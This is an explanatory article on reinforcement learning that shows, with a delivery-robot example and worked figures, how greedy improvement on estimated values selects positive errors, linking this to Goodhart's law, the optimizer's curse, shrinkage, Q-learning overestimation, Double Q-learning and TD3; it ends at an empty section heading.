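# How greedy policy improvement exploits errors in an estimated value function

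## Value functions, greedy improvement and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow its actions. Many of its methods alternate between two steps. The agent estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, then shifts its behaviour towards the actions with the highest estimates. This second step, greedy improvement, can never make the agent worse if the estimates are exact. If they contain errors, it can, because an action may rank highest only because of an error in its favour. Greedy improvement "exploits" errors only in the sense that taking a maximum tends to select them, whether or not anyone intends it.

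### States, actions and values

A reinforcement learning problem has states the agent can be in, actions it can take in each state, and numerical rewards it receives after acting. In the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot starts each run in a lobby. It can go to the near office, where it earns a reward of 0.8 and the run ends, or head for the far office and drop off a letter on the way for a reward of 0.1. At the far office, it can hand over a parcel for a reward of 1 or turn back for a reward of 0. Either choice ends the run.

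Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the return from a run is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Discounting also keeps this sum finite when a task never ends. With γ = 0.9, going to the far office and handing over the parcel earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0.

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and its true return is the discounted sum of rewards it actually earns. For a policy π, the state value V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own choices.

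Suppose the robot begins by choosing its actions with a coin toss in both the lobby and the far office. Half the time it earns 1 at the far office, so the state value there is 0.5. Setting out for the far office therefore has an action value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.8 for the near office. The lobby's state value is the average of the two, 0.675, and the advantages are −0.125 and +0.125. Because an action value depends on what the policy does next, going to the far office has the lower value only because the robot chooses the wrong action there half the time.

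Computing these values for a fixed policy is called policy evaluation. If the agent knows all the probabilities, it can solve for the values, because each state's value equals the expected sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's value. Otherwise, it has to estimate the values from experience, for instance by averaging the returns it has seen.

### Greedy improvement and its guarantee

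Greedy improvement replaces the policy with a new one, π′, that takes the action of highest value in every state:

π′(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

For the coin-tossing robot, this means going to the near office from the lobby and handing over the parcel if it is ever at the far office. The lobby's value rises from 0.675 to 0.8. When the robot evaluates this new policy, it finds that going to the far office is worth 1.0, an advantage of 0.2 over current behaviour, because it would now hand over the parcel there. A second greedy step sends the robot to the far office, and the lobby's value rises to 1.0. A third step changes nothing, and the policy is optimal. Alternating evaluation and improvement in this way is called policy iteration.

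The policy improvement theorem, which goes back to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard in the late 1950s, explains why the numbers only went up. Let V and Q be the values of the old policy and V′ the state value of the new one. If

Q(s, π′(s)) ≥ V(s) in every state s,

then V′(s) ≥ V(s) in every state. The greedy policy always meets the condition, since the largest of several numbers is at least as large as their average. *The Goal*, a set of online notes on policy improvement, gives the version for policies that choose at random: in every state, the old policy's advantages must average at least zero over the new policy's choices. The condition looks at each state separately and at a single departure from the old policy. The conclusion covers the whole future under the new one.

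To see how the proof bridges that distance, let the agent take the new policy's action once, in state s, and then go back to the old policy. By the condition it expects at least as much as before:

V(s) ≤ Q(s, π′(s)) = E[R₁ + γV(S₁)]

Here E stands for the expected value and S₁ for the next state. The condition holds in S₁ as well, so the agent can use the new policy there too without lowering the total:

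V(s) ≤ E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V(S₂)]

Each repetition adds one more step under the new policy and multiplies the leftover term by another factor of γ. That term shrinks towards zero, leaving the new policy's full return, V′(s).

Every line of the argument uses true values. The inequality must hold for the true Q in S₁, S₂ and every other state the *new* policy reaches, including some the old policy may hardly ever have reached. Tracking the size of each step shows that the gain, V′(s) − V(s), is exactly the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path. In the robot's second improvement, that sum is 0.2 in the lobby plus 0 at the far office, which is the rise from 0.8 to 1.0. If the new policy takes actions whose true advantages are negative, the same sum gives the loss.

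### When the values are estimates

Outside small problems, an agent cannot compute an exact value for every state and action, so it relies on an estimated value function, Q̂, usually a neural network that generalises from a limited sample of experience. The greedy step then guarantees only that the chosen action has the highest *estimate*. This does not guarantee that the theorem's condition is met, because that condition concerns the true values, Q.

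Two sets of estimates for the robot's choice in the lobby show what can follow.

| Action | True value | First estimate | Error | Second estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far office | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| Near office | 0.8 | 1.1 | +0.3 | 2.8 | +2.0 |

With the first estimates, the greedy step chooses the near office. The regret, the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one, is 0.2. If the robot was already going to the far office, the greedy step has made its policy worse, even though the highest estimated return is 1.1. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, distinguish an approximate value function from the true value of the greedy policy derived from it, which generally differs from the approximation.

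With the second estimates the errors are far larger and the choice is still right. Write e for the error of an estimate, Q̂ − Q. The greedy step prefers a worse action b to a better action a exactly when

e(b) − e(a) > Q(a) − Q(b)

For the first estimates, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2. For the second, the left side is zero. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) similarly note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all values were uniformly too high, the preferences between actions would not change and the policy need be no worse. A proof in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also relies on the fact that estimates with equal differences between actions have the same greedy policy. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the decision, since the harmful first estimates have a mean squared error of 0.05 and the harmless second ones have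 a mean squared error of 4.

The right side of the inequality is the action gap. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) explain that a larger gap makes confusing the two actions less likely but more harmful. They characterize a whole problem by how quickly the share of states with a small gap shrinks as the threshold for "small" falls. If near-ties are rare enough, Q̂ can be quite inaccurate over much of the state space and still yield the right greedy policy. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the real damage occurs at intermediate gaps, about the size of the noise, where neither the chance of confusion nor the resulting loss is small. In the experiments of *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), a simple change to the standard update rule that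 widened the gap significantly improved performance.

An error that is the same for every action in a state doesn't change the greedy choice there, but it can change the choice one step earlier. Suppose both estimates at the far office were 2 too high. The robot would still choose correctly at the office, but lobby estimates built on those values would be 1.8 too high for the action that leads there and unchanged for the other. Errors passed back this way can make even a much worse action look best.

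### Actors, critics and the source of the data

An agent with two actions can compare their estimated values directly, but a robot arm that can apply any torque within a range has too many possible actions to compare one by one. Actor-critic methods therefore train a separate policy network, the actor, alongside the estimated value function, the critic. The critic learns to predict returns, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. Each update is a small step in the greedy direction, and many updates in a row can come close to fully maximising the critic's estimate.

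Actor-critic algorithms differ in how much the actor depends on the critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) classes both soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) as actor-critic methods. SAC trains the actor directly on Q̂, so errors in the critic affect the policy more directly than in PPO, which relies more on observed rewards and uses a critic of state values mainly to reduce noise.

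In on-policy learning, the policy being trained gathers its own experience, so acting on an overestimate tends to expose it. With the first estimates in the table, the robot goes to the near office, earns 0.8, and over repeated runs lowers its estimate from 1.1. Once that estimate drops below 0.9, the robot tries the far office and learns that its true value is 1.0. Acting greedily doesn't correct underestimates in the same way. If the estimate for the far office had started at 0.7, a purely greedy robot would have settled on the near office and never discovered the error. This is one reason agents take some actions at random.

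In off-policy learning, the data come from a different policy, called the behaviour policy, so an agent can reuse old experience, human demonstrations or the logs of an earlier controller. Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's value from another's data. It requires coverage, which means that the behaviour policy must at least occasionally take every action the evaluated policy would take. In the strictest case, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed. Farahmand and colleagues mention adaptive medical treatment and dialogue with users as problems where new samples may be expensive or impossible to get. If the robot's logs contain no trip to the near office, that trip is an unsupported action. Nothing in the data contradicts an estimate of 1.1 for it, and the robot cannot make the trip to test that estimate.

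A common measure of how far a policy has moved from the one that collected the data, or from the one where training began, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For policies π and μ in a state s it is

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that μ seldom takes. If μ chooses between two actions in the lobby with equal probability and π goes to the far office nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If π always goes there, it is 0.69. If μ never goes there and π sometimes does, it is infinite. Swapping the two policies in the nine-in-ten case gives 0.51, so the order matters. Designers use the divergence to report how hard they have optimised and as a penalty to keep a policy near its starting point.

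### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his statistical work around 1970 had found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money that people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping direct limits on credit in 1971 and steering the money supply through interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held up for a narrower measure. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they raised deposit rates so far that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money just to deposit it again. He saw the same pattern in most developed countries,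 where the relation for the central bank's chosen indicator almost always failed worst.

Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which had invited him, identifies *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984) as the paper that first referred to the law. As usually cited, the law holds that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers extended it from monetary policy to measurement in general. Keith Hoskin, writing on accountability in 1996, put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made a close variant famous the following year.

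In reinforcement learning, the estimated value function Q̂ is the measure, and greedy improvement makes it the target. The critic learns from data that earlier policies produced, and its estimates may be accurate on those data. The greedy step then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates, which also changes the states the agent reaches. Some of those estimates are high because their errors are positive. The underlying statistical effect is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-ranked option to be worth less than its estimate. In the British case, banks and borrowers had interests of their own and changed their conduct when the rules changed. In reinforcement learning, taking the maximum is enough to select the critic's errors, even when nobody responds strategically.

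Goodhart was right to write "tend to", because inaccurate estimates can still serve as a target. The estimates of 3.0 and 2.8 are far from the true values, but they work well because their errors do not favour one action over the other. The counterpart of his narrower measure of money is a critic that still predicts accurately for the actions the old policy took but fails on those the greedy policy now prefers. Testing it on more data from the old policy would not reveal the failure.

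## Why the action that looks best tends to be overestimated

The robot chose wrongly in the lobby because of two errors that happened to point in opposite directions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that such errors do not even out, because an agent that takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the action with the highest one should expect to receive less than that estimate. This happens even in a single choice, without any learning or later steps.

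### The maximum of noisy estimates

An estimate Q̂(a) is unbiased if its errors average to zero, so that E[Q̂(a)] = Q(a). Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher estimate is −1 only if both are, which has probability 1/4, and otherwise it is 1. Its average is therefore 0.5, although each estimate taken alone averages 0.

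The general proof is nearly as short. Let a* be the action with the highest true value and â the action with the highest estimate. By definition,

Q̂(â) ≥ Q̂(a*)

Now average both sides over the noise. The identity of a* doesn't depend on the noise, so its estimate averages to its true value:

E[Q̂(â)] ≥ Q(a*)

The expected maximum of the estimates is thus at least the maximum of the true values. Since no action is worth more than a*, it follows that

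E[Q̂(â) − Q(â)] ≥ 0

In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives essentially this proof. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the middle line from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function. The inequality is strict whenever noise can give a worse action the highest estimate. Unbiasedness guarantees that an estimate is right on average for an action picked in advance, but this guarantee doesn't cover an action the agent picks because its estimate came out high.

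Smith and Winkler's standard example has three options, each with a true value of 0, whose estimates have independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the expected disappointment. Adding options also increases it, but more and more slowly. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten. The tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give 2.51 for a hundred, and the same calculation gives about 3.24 for a thousand. With normal noise, it cannot exceed √(2 ln n) standard deviations for n options, but errors with heavier tails can make it grow much faster.

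These figures assume independent errors. If the two estimates in the opening example were always both too high or both too low, the higher one would average 0 and the curse would disappear, whereas if one were always too high when the other was too low, the higher one would always be 1. Smith and Winkler expect errors to be positively correlated in practice, because estimates for different options often depend on the same quantity, such as the amount of oil in a field that a company could develop in several ways. An error in that quantity doesn't make any option look better than the others, just as the equal errors in the robot's second set of estimates didn't.

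### Disappointment and regret

Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen action minus its true value, Q̂(â) − Q(â). Regret is the true value of the best action minus that of the chosen action, Q(a*) − Q(â). When three options are all worth 0, disappointment averages 0.85, but regret is 0 because no other option was better. Regret can also occur without disappointment. If the robot correctly values the near office at 0.8 but estimates the far office at 0.7 when it is worth 1, it chooses the near office, with a disappointment of 0 and a regret of 0.2.

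Berman and colleagues, who study how firms pick the best version of a product from a randomised experiment, connect the two quantities with an identity:

disappointment = [Q̂(â) − Q(a*)] + regret

The bracket is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option. The parts change as the true values spread out. Smith and Winkler gave their three options the values −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit noise. Their original figures for the expected disappointment were too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them after a reader noticed the error. The table uses the corrected figures and adds the expected regret, calculated for the same set-up.

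| Spacing Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equal and falls as the spacing between them grows. Regret starts at zero, peaks when the spacing is a little under one standard deviation of the noise, and then falls as mistakes become rare. The original figures of 0.22 and 0.05, at spacings of 1 and 2, are the disappointment minus the regret.

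Correcting the overestimate of the winner's value does not necessarily reduce regret. An experimenter can choose the winner on one half of the data and estimate its value on the other half, whose noise did not affect the choice. Berman and colleagues find in simulations that a version of this method, cross-fitting, predicts the winner's value with the least bias when the options are similar. To minimise regret, they recommend choosing the winner by the uncorrected averages, which use all the data.

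Andrew Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post from July, that the optimizer's decisions are not bad, but a naive estimate of what they are worth is too optimistic. Gelman's example is a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation and the decision-maker then chooses between two options. Averaging over many situations doesn't remove the bias, because the maximum of the noisy estimates is taken separately in each one. If the two options are equally good everywhere and the noise has standard deviation 1, the average over a thousand situations is still about 0.56 too high. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, takes a maximum of this kind in every update.

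Gelman's conclusion holds when all the estimates are equally noisy and there is no prior reason to favor any option. The option with the highest estimate is then the best choice given the available information, even if that estimate is too high. When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest one also leads to worse choices.

### Uneven uncertainty

Suppose an agent knows that one action is worth exactly 1. Ten other actions are worth 0, but the agent has only an unbiased estimate of each, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is below 1 with probability 0.841. All ten are below 1 with probability 0.841¹⁰, or about 0.18, so the greedy choice is wrong about 82 per cent of the time.

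On average, the chosen action has an estimated value of 1.59 and a true value of 0.18. Of this 1.41 gap, 0.82 is regret, the value lost by not choosing the good action. The greedy rule does better than picking at random, which would find the good action one time in eleven, but an agent that ignored all ten noisy estimates would choose correctly every time. The error rate would be 16 per cent with only one noisy rival and practically 100 per cent with a hundred. Collecting four times as much data on each of the ten actions would halve the noise and reduce the error rate to 21 per cent.

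The ten actions get chosen because the agent knows so little about them. When errors are widely spread, an estimate is more likely to land far above the truth. It is also more likely to land far below, but this doesn't offset the effect because only the highest estimate is selected. The pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated the same effect in *The best cause will disappoint you*, using a ranking of thirty charities. All their true effects came from one distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 for the other half. One of the poorly measured charities had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time. Choosing from only the well-measured half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing from all thirty.

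Removing a known bias from the estimates can even lead to worse choices on average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, construct a case with twenty options. Ten differ widely in true value, and their estimates are fairly precise but 2 units too high on average. The other ten differ little, and their estimates are only 0.1 too high on average but extremely noisy. Subtracting each group's average bias lowers the precise estimates much more than the noisy ones, which removes an advantage that had partly offset the effect of the noise. The noisy options are then chosen more often, and the average true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4.

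### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value that reflects what the decision-maker knew before making the estimate. Suppose the true values of a class of actions vary normally around a mean m with standard deviation σ, and the noise in the estimates has standard deviation τ. The expected true value, given the estimate, is then

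αQ̂(a) + (1 − α)m, where α = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The factor α is the estimate's reliability, the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences. For titotal's well-measured charities, σ is 100 and τ is 50, so α is 0.8. With a prior mean of 0, an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For the poorly measured charities, α is 0.2, and the same estimate shrinks to 50. Because α depends only on the ratio of σ to τ, a class of actions with twice the noise and twice the spread in true values has equally reliable estimates.

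If every action has the same prior and the same reliability, shrinking the estimates preserves their order. Estimates of 250 and 240 become 200 and 192, so the same action wins with a lower estimated value. The ranking can change when reliabilities or prior means differ. For example, a poorly measured charity with an estimate of 600 drops to 120, below the other two. In titotal's simulation, the correction moved the choice to a well-measured charity about 90 per cent of the time and gave the best average result of the strategies compared.

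Picking the action with the highest shrunken estimate doesn't bring the overestimation back, provided the prior and the noise model are right. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about this remedy, objected that it should, since the correction only produces a new set of estimates to choose from. But the shrunken estimates are unbiased given the original estimates, which the agent knows when it chooses, whereas the original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which it doesn't know. The expected true value of whichever action it picks on that basis therefore equals that action's shrunken estimate. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this for any shape of distribution.

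### When the prior is wrong

The condition on the prior is a strong one. Suppose the agent with one action worth 1 and ten noisy rivals shrinks the noisy estimates towards 0. The stronger the shrinkage, the higher an estimate must be beforehand to beat the known action. The last column of the table gives the chance that the estimate for a rival actually worth 3 falls below that threshold.

| Assumed spread of true values, σ | Reliability α | Estimate needed to beat 1 | Wrong choice if all ten are worth 0 | Chance that an action worth 3 falls short |
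|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 | 1 | 82% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 76% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 21% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | under 0.001% | 98% |

An agent that assumes too wide a spread shrinks its estimates too little, so most of the original problem remains. One that assumes too narrow a spread avoids bad gambles but also rejects good ones. The assumed mean also matters. If the agent shrinks towards 1 instead of 0, a noisy estimate beats the known action whenever it exceeds 1, however strong the shrinkage. The choice is still wrong 82 per cent of the time, and the correction only lowers the stated value.

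Past decisions are the obvious source for a prior, but they usually reveal the true values of only the chosen options, which can be misleading. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated decisions in which consistent optimism caused 44 per cent of the disappointment and selection caused the rest. A standard regression on the chosen options attributed all of the disappointment to optimism. A method that also used the estimates of the rejected options attributed 49 per cent of it to optimism.

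Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, likewise warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. They work at Meta, which runs online experiments on a large scale, and they propose giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that their method has less bias and more accurate error margins than existing methods, even when the model's assumptions fail substantially. That is encouraging for a company with a long record of similar experiments, but an agent facing an action unlike any it has tried has much less data for building a prior.

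Ben-Haim doubts that a decision-maker can usually supply the necessary distributions and suggests a rule that doesn't need them. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that can tolerate the largest estimation error, measured in units of that option's uncertainty, and still meet the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the agent above would always take the known action, since no error can bring its value below 0.5. The decision-maker must still judge how uncertain each estimate is, and the choice of minimum can change which option the rule picks.

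### The winner's curse and regression to the mean

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes oil companies bidding for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each company has its own unbiased estimate, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win. It may pay more than the tract is worth, or make a smaller profit than it expected. In one set of classroom auctions, students bid for jars worth $8.00. Their guesses of the value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

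The winner's curse in auctions has the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse, as Gelman also remarks, but the setting differs. In an auction, many people estimate the value of one thing, and the winner's loss depends on everyone's bids. A rational bidder therefore bids lower to allow for what winning implies, and Thaler notes that the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational. In the optimizer's curse, one decision-maker estimates the values of many things and has no rivals. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) traces both curses to taking the maximum of noisy values, and treats whether bidders lower their bids enough as a separate, strategic question. Usage is loose, however, and Berman and colleagues and the Meta researchers all write "winner's curse" for what happens when a firm picks the best of its own experiments.

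Public procurement can involve both the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. A contractor that wins because it underestimated its costs suffers the winner's curse. The department that awards the contract suffers the optimizer's curse if it treats the lowest bid as its estimate of the final cost. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö analysed 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, nearly always to one of the two lowest bidders. The projects cost $2.77 billion, or 11 per cent, more than the winning bids. Using a model, they estimated that systematic underestimation accounts for only about 24 per cent of that overrun and selection for the rest.

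Regression to the mean is broader than either curse because it occurs even when nobody compares options. If a well-measured charity in titotal's model has an estimate of 250 lives, a second, independent estimate will average 200. Likewise, an estimate of −250 will on average be followed by one of −200. These changes balance out across all charities, so someone who picked charities at random would be neither disappointed nor pleased on average. But someone who always picks the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, because high estimates tend to be followed by lower ones.

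## How overestimation spreads when estimates are trained on estimates

In a single decision, the harm from the optimizer's curse ends with the choice. An agent that learns over many steps usually also uses the inflated maximum as a training target for its estimates of earlier states. Training a value estimate towards a target that itself contains value estimates is called bootstrapping.

### An inflated maximum travels backwards

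Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard example. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one estimate:

Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′). The maximum is an estimate of the value of acting optimally from s′ onwards.

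Suppose the delivery robot's building also has a storeroom, which the robot reaches from the lobby through a hall and up a staircase. These moves earn nothing, and the two shelves in the storeroom are both worth 0, but the estimate for one shelf happens to be 1.5. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the next update at the staircase gives the move into the storeroom a value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. An update in the hall then gives 1.22 for the move to the staircase, and an update in the lobby gives 1.09 for the move to the hall. The far office is worth 1.0, so a greedy robot now heads for the storeroom and earns nothing, even though every reward it observed on the way was accurate.

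An underestimate of the same size would not have spread. If the estimate had been −1.5, the maximum would have been the other shelf's 0, and the update would have passed that back instead. Correcting the shelf's estimate later doesn't immediately correct the others, since the robot must repeat the update at the staircase, in the hall and in the lobby.

### How much each update adds

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. They assumed that all n actions in the next state have the same true value and that their estimates have independent errors, spread uniformly between −ε and ε. One update then overestimates by an average of

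γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The formula follows from the spacing of random points. On average, n random points divide the interval from −ε to ε into n + 1 equal pieces, so the highest point lies 2ε/(n + 1) below the top, at c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The update multiplies c by γ.

If the actions differ in value, the average overestimate is between 0 and γc. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be near the upper end in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and near the lower end in games, where few moves are good.

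They considered how errors accumulate along a path to a goal that pays 1, with no rewards before it. The true value falls by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, and this slope guides the agent. In the worst case, every update along the path adds the full error c, so an estimate q at one step becomes γ(q + c) at the step before. The slope disappears when γ(1 + c) = 1, so Q-learning should fail if γ is greater than 1/(1 + c).

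With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067 and the limit is 0.9375. The table applies their recursion above and below this limit.

| Actions left to reach the goal | True value, γ = 0.9 | Estimate, γ = 0.9 | True value, γ = 0.95 | Estimate, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
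| 5 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.05 |

At γ = 0.9 the estimates are too high but still rise towards the goal, so a greedy agent can reach it, but at γ = 0.95 they rise away from the goal, and the agent stays away. Far from the goal, the overestimate approaches γc/(1 − γ), which is 9c at γ = 0.9 and 99c at γ = 0.99.

Lowering the discount factor can also make learning fail, because it makes the true values far from the goal nearly equal, and a single error can then reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz analysed this case separately, assuming that the agent has learned every value on the path correctly except the first. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, no discount factor works unless ε is below 0.00943, less than 1 per cent of the reward at the goal. With ε = 0.1, the longest path the agent can learn has seven steps, and learning it requires a discount factor between 0.82 and 0.85. These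 limits concern average errors in unfavourable environments, so an individual run may still succeed.

They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. It had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The best of six methods for approximating the values, which interpolated between stored examples, learned well at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no return could exceed 1. The predicted limit on the discount factor appeared even though the experiment broke several of the theory's assumptions, including the assumption that errors are independent.

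### Separating selection from evaluation

The maximum is biased upwards because the same errors determine which action wins and what value it receives. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two jobs. The agent keeps two estimated value functions, Q̂ᴬ and Q̂ᴮ, and uses each new experience to update one of them, picked at random. To update Q̂ᴬ, it selects the next action with Q̂ᴬ but takes that action's value from Q̂ᴮ:

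Q̂ᴬ(s, a) ← Q̂ᴬ(s, a) + α [r + γQ̂ᴮ(s′, a*) − Q̂ᴬ(s, a)], where a* = argmaxₐ′ Q̂ᴬ(s′, a′)

When Double Q-learning updates Q̂ᴬ, it uses Q̂ᴬ to choose the action a* and Q̂ᴮ to estimate that action's value. It swaps the two when it updates Q̂ᴮ. If Q̂ᴬ chooses an action because it overestimates that action's value, Q̂ᴮ is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. So if the estimates in Q̂ᴮ are unbiased and independent of Q̂ᴬ, the estimate for a* equals its true value on average, which cannot exceed the value of the best action.

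A double estimator can still underestimate the best true value, however. Whenever a worse action has the highest estimate under Q̂ᴬ, the target uses that action's lower value, so the average shortfall equals the expected regret of the selection. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options spaced one unit apart, the ordinary maximum is on average 0.22 above the best true value. A double estimator with the same noise would be 0.32 below it. When the options are equally good, there is no regret, so the double estimator is right on average. Splitting the data between two estimators also makes each of them noisier.

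Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 different one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, still far above the $0 value of walking away. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner, without significant underestimation. Both methods provably reach the optimal values given unlimited experience and a separate table entry for every action, but the example shows how long that can take.

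In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, even though its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's after 10,000 steps. As with the robot's first choice in the lobby, performance depended more on the differences between estimates than on their overall level.

### Atari games and the smaller of two critics

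Those experiments used lookup tables, and their errors came from random rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed in 2015 that neither noise nor an inflexible approximator is necessary for overestimation. They fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states. A polynomial flexible enough to pass through every sample had larger errors between samples than a less flexible one, and the maximum over ten such fits was too high almost everywhere. They also proved that if the estimates for m equally good actions are correct on average, with mean squared error C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high, whatever the source of the errors. For five actions and a mean squared error of 0.01, the overestimate is at least 0.05.

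The main experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" used the deep Q-network (DQN), which applies Q-learning with a neural network to Atari video games. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network that it updates periodically. The modified version, Double DQN, selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy.

DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and the scores dropped when the overestimation began. The timing alone doesn't show that overestimation caused the drop, but learning in both games became much more stable when the researchers changed only the target. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100 per cent, the score in Asterix rose from 70 to 180 per cent.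 The median over all games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent.

Overestimation did not always go with worse play. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its returns. In the published scores, Double DQN did better than DQN in 30 games and worse in 18, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63 to 21 per cent. The experiments therefore support a claim about some games and about the average, but they do not explain why less overestimation went with worse play in more than a third of the cases.

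Actor-critic methods compute no explicit maximum, but *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that overestimation persists there and introduced TD3, an algorithm with two critics. Both critics train towards the same target:

r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′, a′), Q̂₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the actor's action with a little random noise added. The target uses the minimum because a critic prone to overestimation gives a rough upper bound on the true value, so the smaller of two such bounds is the better guess. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related fault, that deterministic policies tend to overfit to peaks in the value function. The noise counters this by averaging over nearby actions, which flattens narrow peaks.

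Taking the minimum can also overcorrect. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) notes that TD3's two critics induce underestimation. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) calculated the bias of a method that takes the minimum over N estimators for each action and then the maximum over actions. Under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions, with five equally good actions, the bias before discounting is 0.67ε for one estimator, 0.26ε for two, almost exactly zero for three and −0.18ε for four. The right number of estimators depends on how many actions are nearly tied, which varies from state to state and which an agent doesn't know in advance.

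### Two trained networks and many actions

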